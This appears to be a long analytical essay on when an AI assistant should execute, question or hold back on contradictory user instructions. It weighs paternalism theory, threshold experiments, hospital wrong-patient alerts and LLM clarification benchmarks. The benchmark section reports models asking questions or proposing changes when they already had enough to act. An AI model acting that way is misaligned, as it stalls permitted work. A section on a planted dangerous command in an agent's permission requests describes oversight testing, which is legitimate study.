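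If the company requires confirmations only to avoid lawsuits, the confirmations fail Dworkin's third condition. They are just as annoying, and the company can't defend them as being for the user's benefit.

Dworkin also describes *impure* paternalism, which interferes with more people than it protects. A policy of asking about all 1,000 contradictions does this, because it protects 50 people who didn't mean what they wrote by interrupting 950 who did. One defence is that everyone would agree to the policy in advance, since anyone can make a slip. This is persuasive if the same users appear in both groups over time, but less so to a careful user who changes their mind ten times a day.

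### Autonomy as a cost or as a limit

Under the threshold formula, the assistant never overrules a decision that is certain to be a revision. $L_s$ is the loss from executing a *slip*, so when the probability of a slip is zero, the assistant should obey, however valuable the photos are. This answers the worry that, because the formula seems to treat autonomy as one more loss to add to $L_r$ and weigh against the photos, the assistant could overrule anybody if the photos were valuable enough.

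A hard paternalist would want to add another term. Let $H$ be the harm that users do to themselves by deleting photos on purpose, as the designer judges it. The assistant then obeys only if

$$(1-p)\,L_s < p\,(L_r - H)$$

If $H$ is larger than $L_r$, this condition never holds, and the assistant refuses even when it is certain that the user meant the instruction. Treating autonomy as a limit means excluding $H$ from the calculation.

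Feinberg takes that position. *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) explains that for him it makes no difference how large the harm is or how little coercion would prevent it, because "sovereignty is an all or nothing concept". The best argument for this is that a right to decide is worth little if it lasts only as long as somebody else approves of the decision. Once $H$ is in the formula, users control their photos only when the designer's estimate of $H$ is low. Feinberg makes a similar point about smoking. A state that banned it outright would be telling smokers who know the risks that their judgment of what is worthwhile is less reasonable than its own.

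Arneson replies that any right can be infringed a little or a lot. Stealing a spare shirt button violates a property right but barely harms the interest the right protects. Interference with someone's choices can also be slight, and it might prevent enormous harm. Arneson calls it fanaticism to forbid the interference in every such case. Suppose a user, after a quarrel, orders the assistant to erase every photo of their brother, knowing there are no copies. A one-day delay would frustrate the user very little and might save photos they would miss for the rest of their life.

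Others support weighing for different reasons. Conly, in *Against Autonomy*, argues that people are so often irrational that their choices defeat their own goals. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, finds two arguments in Mill, one from utility and one from the absolute value of free choice. He holds that the first can establish only a presumption against interference.

Arneson also argues that soft paternalism puts too much weight on the line between choices that are just voluntary enough and those that fall just short. An impulsive person may like being impulsive and regard rash decisions as their own. This objection is weaker against the rule for slips, because that rule depends only on what the user meant, and someone who deletes the photos on impulse did mean to delete them.

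For an assistant, the limit is the better rule, mostly for reasons that someone who favours weighing can accept. A designer knows little about why a stranger wants a folder deleted, so any estimate of $H$ will be poor, and a designer who relied on it would overrule many users at once. Arneson's argument is strongest for short delays that the user knows about and can waive. It doesn't justify keeping a hidden copy after a user has asked for permanent deletion, which would deceive the user as well as interfere with their choice.

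Designers can also discourage a choice without forbidding it, for instance by making the user type a folder's full name before deleting it. Mill and Feinberg disagree about such measures. Mill says a tax on alcohol meant only to make it harder to get differs from prohibition only in degree. Feinberg allows that the state might use taxes and regulation to make smoking less attractive. Typing the name is easy to defend as a way to catch slips, because it makes the user look at the year in the name. But a designer who requires it to make people give up on deleting things has put $H$ back into the calculation.

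### Whose valuation counts

Feinberg lists what a person should consider before taking a risk: how probable and how serious the harm is, how likely the action is to achieve its goal, how much the goal is worth to them, and whether there is a safer way to achieve it. He calls the worth of the goal "intimately personal", which makes it hard for an outsider to judge. This suggests a division of labour between designer and user, since the designer often knows better whether a backup exists or how long the recycle bin keeps files, but only the user knows what the photos are worth and how much deleting them matters.

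An average of users' valuations can be wrong for many of them. Suppose half of all users would lose 100 if the assistant wrongly deleted a folder, and half would lose 2. The assistant should obey users in the first group when the probability of revision is above 99%, and users in the second when it is above 67%, but the average loss of 51 gives a threshold of 98% for everyone. At a 95% probability, the assistant would hold back for both groups. For users in the second group, holding back has an expected loss of 0.95, compared with 0.10 for obeying.

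Letting users set their own threshold avoids this and provides the consent relevant to Dworkin's definition. The objection is that users may choose carelessly. Someone irritated by three questions in a row might turn off all questions and lose a family archive six months later.

The setting can still have been the user's own choice even if they later regret it. As Arneson explains Feinberg's view, the present self is the rightful caretaker of the future self's interests, so young people are entitled to take up smoking even if they know that older people tend to regret it. But Feinberg also requires the choice to be informed, and the standard is stricter when the harm is severe and irreversible. A checkbox labelled "Fewer interruptions" doesn't meet that standard, though one labelled "If you type the wrong folder name, I will delete that folder without asking" comes much closer.

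Arneson also objects on grounds of fairness. Some people are worse at making choices, often through no fault of their own, and they gain the most from protection. Arneson therefore suspects that opposition to paternalism is an "ideology of the good choosers". Similarly, the users who would set a threshold well may be the ones who rarely need it. A cautious default helps those who never open the settings, and separate settings for different actions let an irritated user turn off questions about opening folders but keep those about deleting them.

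Users can also make slips when they change the setting. Someone who types 9% instead of 90% has told the assistant that executing a slip is about a tenth as bad as blocking a revision. The assistant should ask the user to confirm a change like that, because it affects every later deletion.

### Instructions meant to bind the later self

A *Ulysses contract* is an instruction to disregard a later, contrary instruction from the same person. It is named after Odysseus (Ulysses in Latin), who wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them not to release him, whatever he said. Suppose a user going through a divorce tells an assistant, "Don't let me delete any photos this month, even if I tell you to." Two weeks later, the user writes, "Delete the 2024 folder."

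The new instruction may well be a revision, and the assistant may be certain of it. Under the threshold formula, the assistant should then obey, because the formula gives full authority to a person's latest decision. But the user tried to limit that authority in advance.

On Feinberg's view, as Arneson describes it, control over one's life includes making commitments, so a past voluntary choice can rightfully restrict a present one. As Cornell says, Odysseus's restraint doesn't seem objectionable, because he asked for it. But Mill argues that nobody can sell themselves into slavery, because "it is not freedom, to be allowed to alienate his freedom". He thinks this reasoning applies beyond slavery, but also that practical life limits it everywhere. Someone who has some photos locked for a month gives up very little freedom.

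The harder objection is that people change. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit large estates. He signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to. In middle age he loses his ideals and asks her to revoke it. One might say that he is now, in effect, a different person, whom the young man had no right to bind. The reply is that he made the arrangement because he foresaw this change, so the change itself can't cancel it.

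An assistant can avoid much of this difficulty by treating only explicit locks as binding. A user who writes "Keep everything from 2024" is stating a current wish without ruling out a later change of mind, so a revision replaces it. For contracts, Mill recommends what Bentham called "preappointed evidence", meaning formalities such as signatures and witnesses that later show the agreement was genuine. An assistant could similarly ask the user to state what the lock covers, when it ends and how to lift it early, perhaps after a two-day wait or with a friend's agreement. This would also catch locks set by mistake.

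When the terms are unclear, the assistant should favour whichever instruction keeps both options open. In the divorce case, that is the earlier instruction, because the user can still delete the photos next month. If the earlier instruction was "Delete these at midnight, even if I beg you not to", and the user begs, the assistant should pause the deletion.

### Unequal burdens

A rule that treats everyone alike can burden some people more than others. Mill observes that "every increase of cost is a prohibition" to those who can't afford the higher price. Confirmation requests impose a burden of effort. Suppose a user with a motor impairment needs ten times as much effort as most people to answer a question or repeat a request, so that $k = 2$ and $L_r = 10$, with $L_s$ still at 100. The assistant should then obey without asking once the probability of revision reaches 98%, instead of 99.8%.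 With the standard 99.8% threshold, this user has to answer questions that take more effort than the protection is worth.

In the thousand contradictions, the best rule that didn't let the assistant ask questions was to follow a new instruction only if the user mentioned the earlier one. That rule would block every revision by a terse writer who never mentions earlier instructions. People writing in a second language might also mention them less often, or in ways that the assistant misreads. The assistant could reduce this error by comparing each message with how that person usually writes, since leaving out the earlier instruction means little if the user never mentions one.

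These arguments come from the model and from Mill, not from measurements. To test them, a developer could compare how often the assistant blocks revisions by different groups of users and how long each group takes to answer a question.

The same people may also gain more from being asked. A tremor or dyslexia could make slips more common, and fewer questions would then mean more lost files. A designer also should not assign a stricter threshold to everyone who writes in a second language. On Cornell's account, that would insult them more than an occasional question would, because it would imply a general doubt about their competence. Letting people answer with a single key or a spoken word reduces the burden without requiring the assistant to guess who has a disability.

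## Experiments with people: setting thresholds and answering confirmation requests

The calculations so far assume that somebody sets the threshold correctly, and they use invented figures for the share of slips that users catch. Psychologists have tested whether people adjust a threshold when one kind of error is worse than the other. Hospitals and software companies have tested how often people notice a mistake when a computer asks them to confirm it.

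### People move the cut-off too little

In a typical laboratory task, a person sees an ambiguous stimulus, assigns it to category A or B, and earns points. Suppose a correct A earns three points, a correct B earns one, and errors earn nothing. If the categories are equally common, the person should answer A unless B is more than three times as probable. Someone who only wanted to be right as often as possible would choose the more probable category, which is a threshold ratio of 1. Since the 1960s, experimenters have usually found that people settle between 1 and 3, even when they are instructed and paid to earn as much as they can. Psychologists call this *conservative* placement, meaning that the shift from 1 toward 3 is too small, not that people err on the side of safety.

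People seem to handle base rates better than payoffs. Maddox reports in a 2002 review (abstract reproduced by the Behaviorist Book Club) that people set nearly optimal cut-offs when one category is more common, but set them further from optimal when one category has a larger payoff, even if the best cut-off is the same in both cases.

In the photo folder case, with evidence of strength $d' = 2$, someone who adjusted fully for the rarity of slips but only half as much as they should for the harm of executing one would use a cut-off of 0.68 instead of 1.83. They would execute 12 of the 50 slips instead of 2, and the loss would rise from 579 to about 1,330.

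Newer experiments with larger samples confirm that people shift their cut-offs too little. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (2026) reports four conditions, each with about 200 people, that changed either what participants expected to see or what they could earn. In all four, people moved their cut-offs in the right direction but not as far as the best position. This happened with expectations as well as rewards, so the advantage Maddox found for base rates may depend on the task.

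People do especially badly when they have almost no evidence. The weaker the evidence, the further they should shift their threshold, and when the evidence is useless, they should give the safer answer every time. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes experiments in which participants had little or no memory to rely on and one kind of error had serious consequences in the task. They still made that error at least 25% of the time on average, despite a reprimand after each one. Results were similar when the error cost them their own money. A third experiment left out the study phase, so there was nothing to remember, and most participants still relied partly on information they knew to be worthless.

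An assistant with no useful evidence about the photo folder should always hold back, for a loss of 950. If it executed a quarter of the slips, as these participants did, those slips alone would produce a loss of 1,250.

Psychologists disagree about why people shift their cut-offs too little. Maddox and Bohil proposed in 1998 that people compromise between being right and maximizing the reward. In the folder example, such a person would delete too readily, because obeying is right 95% of the time. The flat maximum that Winterfeldt and Edwards described offers another explanation, since people have little reason to keep adjusting a cut-off when the improvement is barely noticeable. This explanation seems less convincing for the memory experiments, in which participants could still have avoided many serious errors.

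People may also misjudge the probabilities or use a poor rule, such as *probability matching*, which means choosing each answer as often as it is correct. If 95% of instructions were revisions, someone using this rule would delete the folder 95% of the time, whatever the losses.

*Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* compares two versions of one task to separate these explanations. People chose between two categories in one version and set the cut-off themselves in the other. They shifted too little in both, but the shortfall was larger when they chose between categories. If misjudged probabilities were the whole explanation, the shortfalls should have been similar, so the difference suggests a poor decision rule such as matching. The task varied base rates, not payoffs, so it can't explain why people underreact to payoffs.

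Designers should therefore set the threshold once, as a number, instead of having reviewers judge each case. They should calculate it from the losses rather than choose what feels cautious enough, because people who set a threshold directly still moved it too little.

### Orders for the wrong patient

Some of the best evidence on confirmation requests comes from hospitals, where clinicians enter orders by computer and occasionally put them in the wrong patient's record. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, detected these slips automatically by searching for orders that a clinician had placed, quickly retracted, and then placed again for another patient. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, the retraction had to come within ten minutes and the new order within another ten.

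Of 223 such events, 170 (76%) were real wrong-patient orders. The search identified 5,246 wrong-patient orders in four hospitals in 2009, whereas voluntary reports had suggested only about nine a year for an average hospital. According to Columbia University, one clinician in six had placed an order for the wrong patient.

Like an assistant, the researchers had to distinguish slips from changes of mind, but they could telephone the clinician who placed the order. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, describe the procedure they use for newer versions of the search. An interviewer calls the clinician within six hours and asks open questions about what happened. Two other clinicians then classify the event independently. If a test result arrived after the first order, or if both orders were reasonable,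 the event does not count as an error. The errors they count include orders placed through lack of knowledge, which are mistakes rather than slips in the sense used here.

The size of a change can also be evidence. Spector and colleagues note that changing an insulin order from 29 units to 30 may only reflect what the pharmacy has available, while a change from 3 to 30 probably corrects an error. An assistant could look for similar clues, such as a folder name that differs by one digit from a more plausible one. Interruptions are another clue. In interviews about the wrong-patient orders, they accounted for 81% of the errors, and clicking on a neighbouring name for only 11%. An assistant therefore has some reason to be more suspicious when it knows its user has just returned from another task.

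In the second phase of their study, Adelman and colleagues randomly divided 4,028 clinicians into three groups and followed 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw an alert showing the patient's name, gender and age, and had to click once to continue. Another had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open. The third group ordered as usual. Compared with the third group, the odds of a retract-and-reorder event were 16% lower with the alert (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%) and 40% lower with re-entry (29% to 50%). Because the alert's interval extends down to 2%, its effect may have been very small.

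*Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a similar check at a hospital in the Bronx and reports that re-entry added 6.6 seconds to a session. In *Intercepting wrong-patient orders in a computerized provider order entry system* (2015), Green, Hripcsak and colleagues tested a different design in five emergency departments. Clinicians had to confirm the patient's identity in a box they could not close for 2.5 seconds.

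| Check | Tested by | Reduction in suspected wrong-patient orders | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Adelman and colleagues | 16% (odds) | One click |
| Re-entry | Adelman and colleagues | 40% (odds) | 6.6 seconds |
| Confirmation with a delay | Green and colleagues | 30% at first, 25% after two years | 4.2 seconds |
| Re-entry | The Bronx hospital | 35% | 6.2 seconds, or 4.0 for experienced users |

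The later tests support the trial, but their designs are weaker. Green and colleagues did not assign clinicians at random, though they compared the emergency departments with hospital wards that had no check. The Bronx hospital had no comparison group. Its suspected errors fell from about six a week to about four a week during the eight weeks measured. That is about 17 fewer than expected in total, and chance could explain part of the drop.

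These reductions give rough values for the catch rate, $r$. About a quarter of the retract-and-reorder events were not wrong-patient errors. If the checks had no effect on those events, the alert prevented about 21% of the real errors and re-entry about 52%. In the folder example, the one-click alert would be just above the minimum useful catch rate of 0.20, and re-entry would reduce the loss by only about 6%. The gain would be even smaller in practice, because re-entry takes longer than answering the question assumed in that calculation.

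An assistant could probably do better than these checks, because it can ask less often and more specifically. The clinicians saw a check in every session, though only about 58 orders in 100,000 were for the wrong patient. The file assistant asks only when two instructions conflict, and it can tell the user what the conflict is.

The hospital searches also detect only the errors that clinicians noticed and corrected themselves, as Spector and colleagues acknowledge. Those errors did little harm. An alert might mainly prevent slips that people would soon have noticed anyway, and fail to prevent those they would never have noticed. Spector and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that noticed and unnoticed errors have the same causes. That is plausible, but whether somebody notices an error also depends on what happens after it.

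### How a few seconds add up

The check that Green and colleagues tested took only 4.2 seconds. NEJM Journal Watch reports that it added 2.1 minutes per shift and that wrong-patient orders fell from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000. But most checks interrupted someone who had the right patient, so preventing one suspected error took almost 1,300 checks, or 1.5 hours of physicians' time.

Most of those errors would have done no harm. Spector and colleagues write that errors caught in time are up to 100 times as common as errors that reach the patient. If the ratio is 100 and the check prevents both kinds equally well, preventing one error that reaches a patient takes about 150 hours of physicians' time. That may still be worthwhile, since the wrong drug can kill somebody, but it wouldn't be for most computer files.

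Most of the benefit remained after two years, so clinicians did not simply get used to the check and stop reading it. The compulsory delay may have helped. At one large American health system, clinicians closed 67% of inpatient pop-up alerts in under three seconds in 2015 and 2016, which is hardly long enough to read them and think. Green and colleagues also found that people looked at the box slightly longer when they went on to report that they had the wrong patient (4.9 seconds compared with 4.1).

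Re-entry takes more than a click, but people can still do it without thinking. In the Bronx hospital, the prompt left the patient's details visible at the top of the screen. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* suggests that some clinicians may have copied the initials and birth year from there. If the wrong record was open, they would have copied the wrong patient's details and still passed the check.

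Making a user type a folder's name before deleting it has the same problem. If "2024" is on the screen, the user can copy it while still thinking of 2014. The assistant could instead ask "Which year do you want to delete?" without showing the answer. A reply of "2014" would then reveal the slip. This question takes more effort to answer than a yes-or-no question, so it suits permanent deletions better than everyday ones.

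Expecting a check may make people more careful. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023), a review of 15 American studies, mentions clinicians who noticed they had the wrong patient before the re-entry prompt appeared. This evidence is anecdotal, and the review found very little research on how people discover their own errors.

A question about something else can also reveal a slip. Lambert (2022) tested alerts about the condition a clinician was ordering a drug to treat. A doctor who cannot find the expected condition in the record may realise that they have opened the wrong patient's record. The rate at which clinicians abandoned an order and re-entered it for another patient rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000 orders. This suggests that the alerts exposed slips before the orders went through. But retractions of completed orders changed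 only slightly, so it is less clear how many errors the alerts prevented.

### Making a slip visible without a question

Hospitals have also tried displaying a photograph of the patient. In *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (2020), the odds of a wrong-patient order were 28% lower for patients whose photograph appeared in the record, and 43% lower after adjustment for other differences between the groups. The two groups may also have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

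Adelman later led a trial that compared ways of showing the photograph. AHRQ's *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety* reports that a photograph at the edge of the screen reduced errors about as well as one in a pop-up that the clinician had to click. Using both was not significantly better than using only the photograph at the edge. Adelman concluded that the pop-up was probably not worth the extra burden.

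For the photo folder, the equivalent would be a row of thumbnails next to the user's instruction. A user who meant 2014 might notice a picture from last summer, while one who meant 2024 would not have to answer anything. In the model, the thumbnails count as a question with $k$ close to zero. They only work if the user is looking at the screen, and they would help little with a folder of spreadsheets.

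Better names can prevent some slips. Newborn babies often have temporary names in hospital records, so an intensive care unit may have a Babygirl Jackson and a Babygirl Johnson side by side. One unit switched to names such as Wendysgirl Jackson, using the mother's first name. Columbia University reports that the odds of a wrong-patient order were 36% lower after the change than before it. Folders called "2014" and "2024" are easy to confuse in the same way. An assistant that suggested the name "2014 duplicates" would lower the base rate of slips without having to ask about each deletion.

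American guidance once recommended that hospitals let clinicians open only one patient record at a time, but a randomised trial with 3,356 clinicians and 12.1 million orders found that this did not reduce wrong-patient orders. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* that clinicians under such restrictions found risky workarounds, such as using a colleague's login, and that the new guidance drops the recommendation. A file assistant that obstructs too many deletions could likewise lead users to delete folders themselves, without the assistant's recycle bin or its warning about the earlier instruction.

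### Approving an agent's commands

In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which describes an experiment on people supervising its programming agent, Claude Code. Many such agents ask for permission before they run a command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured. Approving the command did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

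Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

If users caught their own slips at the same rate, an assistant that asked about all 1,000 contradictions would have a loss of

$$200 + 5{,}000 \times (1 - 0.136) = 4{,}520$$

That is more than four times the loss from always holding back. Asking selectively doesn't help either, because 0.136 is below the minimum useful catch rate of 0.20. But that minimum depends on how annoying a question is. If $k$ were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the assistant should still ask when the probability of a revision is between 98.9% and 99.6%.

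There is reason to doubt that the 13.6% figure applies to slips. The testers were reviewing an agent's commands in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk. A user who typed 2024 knows which folder they meant, and the assistant can remind them of what they said an hour ago, both of which should raise the catch rate.

Other differences point the opposite way. The planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas "delete the 2024 photo folder" looks ordinary. People may also read what they expect to read, as Norman's driver did when repeatedly asking for the window. To find the right figure, researchers would need to record what people meant before they gave an instruction, wait for natural slips or induce some, and then ask for confirmation. The experiment could compare "Are you sure?" with a question that quotes the earlier instruction.

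The decline during a session may not be due entirely to habituation. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures of 17% and 5% come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through them fastest. If habituation explains the whole decline, it was steep, at 12 percentage points over roughly 50 requests, or about 0.24 points per request.

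The earlier illustration of habituation assumed 0.01 points. If the figure is 0.24 instead, and a user will face another 50 questions, of which one in 60 concerns a slip, each additional question adds about 0.2 to the expected loss by making later ones less effective, doubling the expected loss from asking it. In the hospitals, by contrast, a check kept most of its effect for two years, which suggests that habituation depends on the design. Those clinicians always saw the same simple question and had to wait before they could answer, while the testers faced a stream of commands that they had to read and understand.

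Anthropic also had an automated checker review the planted commands, and it blocked 89% of them. The testers caught only six of the 116 it let through. Adding human review would therefore have raised the checker's catch rate by less than one percentage point.

A high catch rate alone doesn't show that the checker can tell dangerous commands from harmless ones, because a program that blocked everything would catch 100% of the dangerous ones. Comparing the checker with the human reviewers on this ability also requires knowing what share of harmless commands each blocks. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it used the experiment to support making the automated checker the default. Even so, the human reviewers' poor performance is hard to explain away, because they were professionals who knew they were in a study, and 910 of them approved the command.

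### When to check a long job

In a task with many steps, a user can check the work after every step, at the end, or at chosen points in between. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as booking a trip and editing an image. Seven disliked waiting until the end to check the result. But checking every step was no better, and one participant said of it, "I'd rather do it myself".

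When something had gone wrong, people usually looked at the final result, searched the steps from the beginning for the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the rest. Zhou and colleagues built a model of the time this takes. Suppose there are $n$ steps between checks and each is correct with probability $p$. Leaving aside any errors the agent makes while redoing the work, the expected time for the check and any repairs is

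$$t_{\text{confirm}} + \sum_{m=1}^{n} p^{m-1}(1-p)\left[m\,t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{correct}} + (n-m+1)\,t_{\text{redo}}\right]$$

The term $p^{m-1}(1-p)$ is the probability that the first error occurs at step $m$. The user then inspects $m$ steps to find it, and the agent repeats everything from that step onwards. The full model also includes the time needed for the rest of the task. It works backwards from the last step, finding the best next checkpoint for every possible starting point.

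Zhou and colleagues used a shopping task with eight steps, each of which had an 87.5% chance of being correct and took 20 seconds to redo. If the user checks only at the end, the formula gives an average of 3.4 repeated steps, or 68 seconds of rework. Adding a check after step four reduces this to 2.2 steps, or 44 seconds. The added check saves time if it takes less than 24 seconds, even without counting the time saved because the error is easier to find.

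They then tested the model with 48 people, each of whom did shopping, image-editing and video-game tasks both with a single check at the end and with the model's checkpoints. The agents were simulated so that errors would occur at planned points. Average completion time fell from 265 seconds with the single check to 229 with the checkpoints, a reduction of 13.54%. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the model's schedule, seven preferred to check at the end, and two had no preference.

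The benefit of intermediate checks depended on where the error was. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, they added 4.5%, because the earlier checks had found nothing and the agent had little to redo anyway.

The average saving applies only to tasks in which the agent made an error, because all the paired comparisons contained one. At the model's success rates, an agent would complete about a third of tasks without error, and intermediate checks can only slow those down. If the checks added 4.5% to the completion time of those tasks, as they did when errors came late, the average saving across all tasks would be about 8%.

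Participants also had good reason to look carefully because six of their seven tasks contained an error, whereas Anthropic's testers had one dangerous command among dozens of requests. In the model, people always recognise an incorrect result when they check it (a catch rate of 1). But even in the small study with eight people, participants missed an error in five of 40 trials. With less reliable checking, some early errors would remain at the end, and the intermediate checks would save less time.

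Time is also the only loss in the model. Repeating a shopping task takes another few minutes, but repeating a task can't undo a permanent deletion. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money, emotional burden and risk to the calculation, and requiring checks before high-stakes actions. Participants similarly preferred more checks for an elaborate trip and fewer for groceries, though the agents often failed at the shopping tasks that people considered trivial.

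A contradictory instruction at the start of a long job resembles an error at the first step. Suppose a user tells an assistant to leave the 2024 photos alone, then later asks it to build an album from them. If the user meant 2014, every later step is wasted, so the assistant should ask before it begins. If the instruction affects only the last step, such as which relative should receive the finished album, the assistant can do the rest first and ask when the user looks at the result.

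## Experiments with language models: when they act and when they ask

A well-designed confirmation request helps little if the assistant shows it at the wrong moment. Researchers have tested how well language models choose between acting and asking. Most of these tests used simulated users, and many did not vary how much harm an error would do.

### Telling a change of mind from a stray remark

The test closest to the photo folder example is a benchmark of 2,400 conversations that Hossain and colleagues built alongside their CAPTURE memory system. In some conversations, a simulated user's preferences change suddenly or gradually. In others, the user is sarcastic, makes a typing error or gives a weak hint, and the assistant should leave its memory unchanged.

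In CAPTURE, a small language model extracts the claim from each message, along with its scope and how long it seems meant to last. A second component, the gate, gives a probability to each of six actions: keep the old preference, add a new one, narrow the old one to a particular setting, revise it, quarantine the claim, or ask the user. The gate asks when no action stands out clearly enough, but it can ask at most one question in twelve interactions.

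The system stores a quarantined claim without using it, and discards it after 14 days unless later messages support it. It overwrites a long-standing preference only after two confident claims in separate sessions or three in one session. This makes sense for a preference about email style, which will come up again, but less sense for a one-off command, because a user who wants photos deleted before selling a laptop can't wait for a second session.

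The table compares CAPTURE with a memory that favours the most recent information, and with a filter that accepts only claims directly from the user.

| System | Genuine updates accepted | False updates accepted | Approximate $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% | 2.3 |
| Recency-based memory | 85.7% | 41.2% | 1.3 |
| Source filter | 74.1% | 19.6% | 1.5 |

Hossain and colleagues do not report $d'$, the measure of how well evidence separates two cases, so the last column estimates it from their rates using the bell-curve model. These estimates are rough because the genuine and false updates came from different sets of conversations and the two rates measure different outcomes. One is whether the assistant's responses followed a genuine update, and the other is whether a false update entered its usable memory. If we instead count how often genuine evidence became available for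 responses, the values are about 2.5, 1.8 and 1.7. CAPTURE has the highest value either way, but the order of the other two depends on the measure.

If the rates in the table also applied to the thousand contradictions, CAPTURE would lose about 602, the source filter 1,226 and the recency-based memory 2,196. Always holding back loses 950, so only CAPTURE would improve on it. CAPTURE would still act too often, since a system using the best cut-off for evidence of this strength would execute 3% of slips rather than 8.9% and lose about 464.

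The figures for slips could be better or worse. Hossain and colleagues do not give a separate rate for typing errors, which are only one of the three kinds of false update. A typing error that garbles a word is easier to spot than one that turns 2014 into 2024. On the other hand, most of the genuine updates that CAPTURE missed were weak hints, whereas a command to delete a folder is direct. The source filter seems the least promising model for a file assistant, because slips, like genuine updates, come directly from the user.

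CAPTURE was fairly good at choosing when to ask. Of the questions it asked, 79% came at points that called for one, and it asked at 70% of those points. A simpler system with the same quota scored 56% and 47%. The quota alone is therefore a poor guide to how useful the questions will be.

### Asking when the answer changes nothing

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested whether models recognise when no answer to a clarifying question would change what they should do. In one of their four kinds of problem, the model must choose an apartment for a group when one person's preference between two options is unknown. The model should choose an apartment if the same one is best either way, and ask if the best choice depends on the missing preference. When no apartment meets the group's requirements, asking about preferences can't help, so the model should propose relaxing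 one.

Li and colleagues built matched pairs of tasks, in which one task called for action and the other for a question or a relaxed requirement. GPT-6-Astra got 303 (14%) of the 2,160 action tasks wrong, compared with 18 (0.8%) of the 2,160 others. Claude-5-Sonnet got 468 (22%) and 83 (4%) wrong, respectively. Both models usually asked or proposed a change when they needed to, but they sometimes also did so when they already had enough information to act.

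An assistant that deletes files permanently would do better to err in this direction. But the tasks included no information about how much harm either error would do, so the models' caution was not a response to the stakes. It may largely reflect faulty reasoning. To see that a missing preference doesn't matter, a model has to work out the best apartment under each possibility and notice that it is the same each time.

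The results depended on how the model had to present its answer. Li and colleagues gave three models the same 2,160 tasks in three formats: the original prompt, one that spelled out what the answer had to contain, and one that also required supporting evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference.

| Correct decisions | GPT-6-Astra | Claude-5-Sonnet | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
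| Original prompt | 92.6% | 85.7% | 92.1% |
| Explicit format | 94.6% | 90.6% | 95.8% |
| Explicit format with evidence | 97.6% | 94.2% | 97.0% |

A developer could use the same technique for contradictions by having the assistant write down what it would do if the instruction were a slip and what it would do if the instruction were a revision. The results also suggest that a developer can't measure a model's threshold for asking once and assume it will stay the same, because a change of output format may alter it.

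### Stakes and the price of a question

Dong and colleagues varied the stakes when they tested their value-of-information agent. In a guessing game, the agent identified one of 100 animals for a reward of 1 or diagnosed one of 15 medical conditions for a reward of 10. In other tasks, it recommended flights based on a user's past choices and shopped from vague requests. They ran the agent with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared it with agents that asked no questions, asked a fixed number, asked whenever they saw fit, or asked until their confidence passed a tuned threshold.

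Their agent matched or beat the best of these in nearly every condition, and with Gemini it also responded to stakes roughly as the formula prescribes. When the penalty per question rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the average number of questions fell from 8.5 to 4.2 for an animal but only from 7.6 to 7.0 for a diagnosis. With GPT-4.1, the same increase barely changed the averages, which went from 11.8 to 11.5 for an animal and from 8.1 to 8.0 for a diagnosis.

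The agent asked too much when the penalty for asking was higher. In a further test with Gemini, it scored 1.38 at a penalty of 0.10, while the best competing rule scored 2.28. At a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. An agent that valued its questions correctly would do at least as well on average as one that never asks, because it can always choose not to ask, so this agent must have overestimated their value.

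Dong and colleagues chose the rewards of 1 and 10 and built them into the calculation. The experiment shows that an agent can use stakes it is given, which is easier than judging what a folder of photos is worth to its owner. The stakes also differed from those of a deletion. A wrong diagnosis and a wrong animal both scored zero, so an error meant missing a reward rather than causing damage.

Without the calculation, the number of questions the model asked had little relation to the stakes. When GPT-4.1 decided for itself when to stop, it asked roughly 18 questions to identify an animal and roughly six to make a diagnosis worth ten times as much. There were more animals than diseases to choose from, which explains some of the difference.

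*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) varied the penalty for checking instead. In its simplest task, one of three boxes contains a prize. The model can look inside a box before choosing, but each look multiplies the value of the prize by a discount. If the discount is 0.9, the model should choose a box once it is more than 90% sure that the prize is inside, and if it is 0.5, more than 50% sure. The threshold falls as the penalty for checking grows, just as the upper threshold for asking falls when $k$ rises.

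Qwen3-8B, a small model, followed the best strategy in 94% of trials when its prompt stated the probability for each box and it could reason before answering. The rate was 20% when it had the probabilities but couldn't reason first, and 23% when it could reason but didn't have the probabilities.

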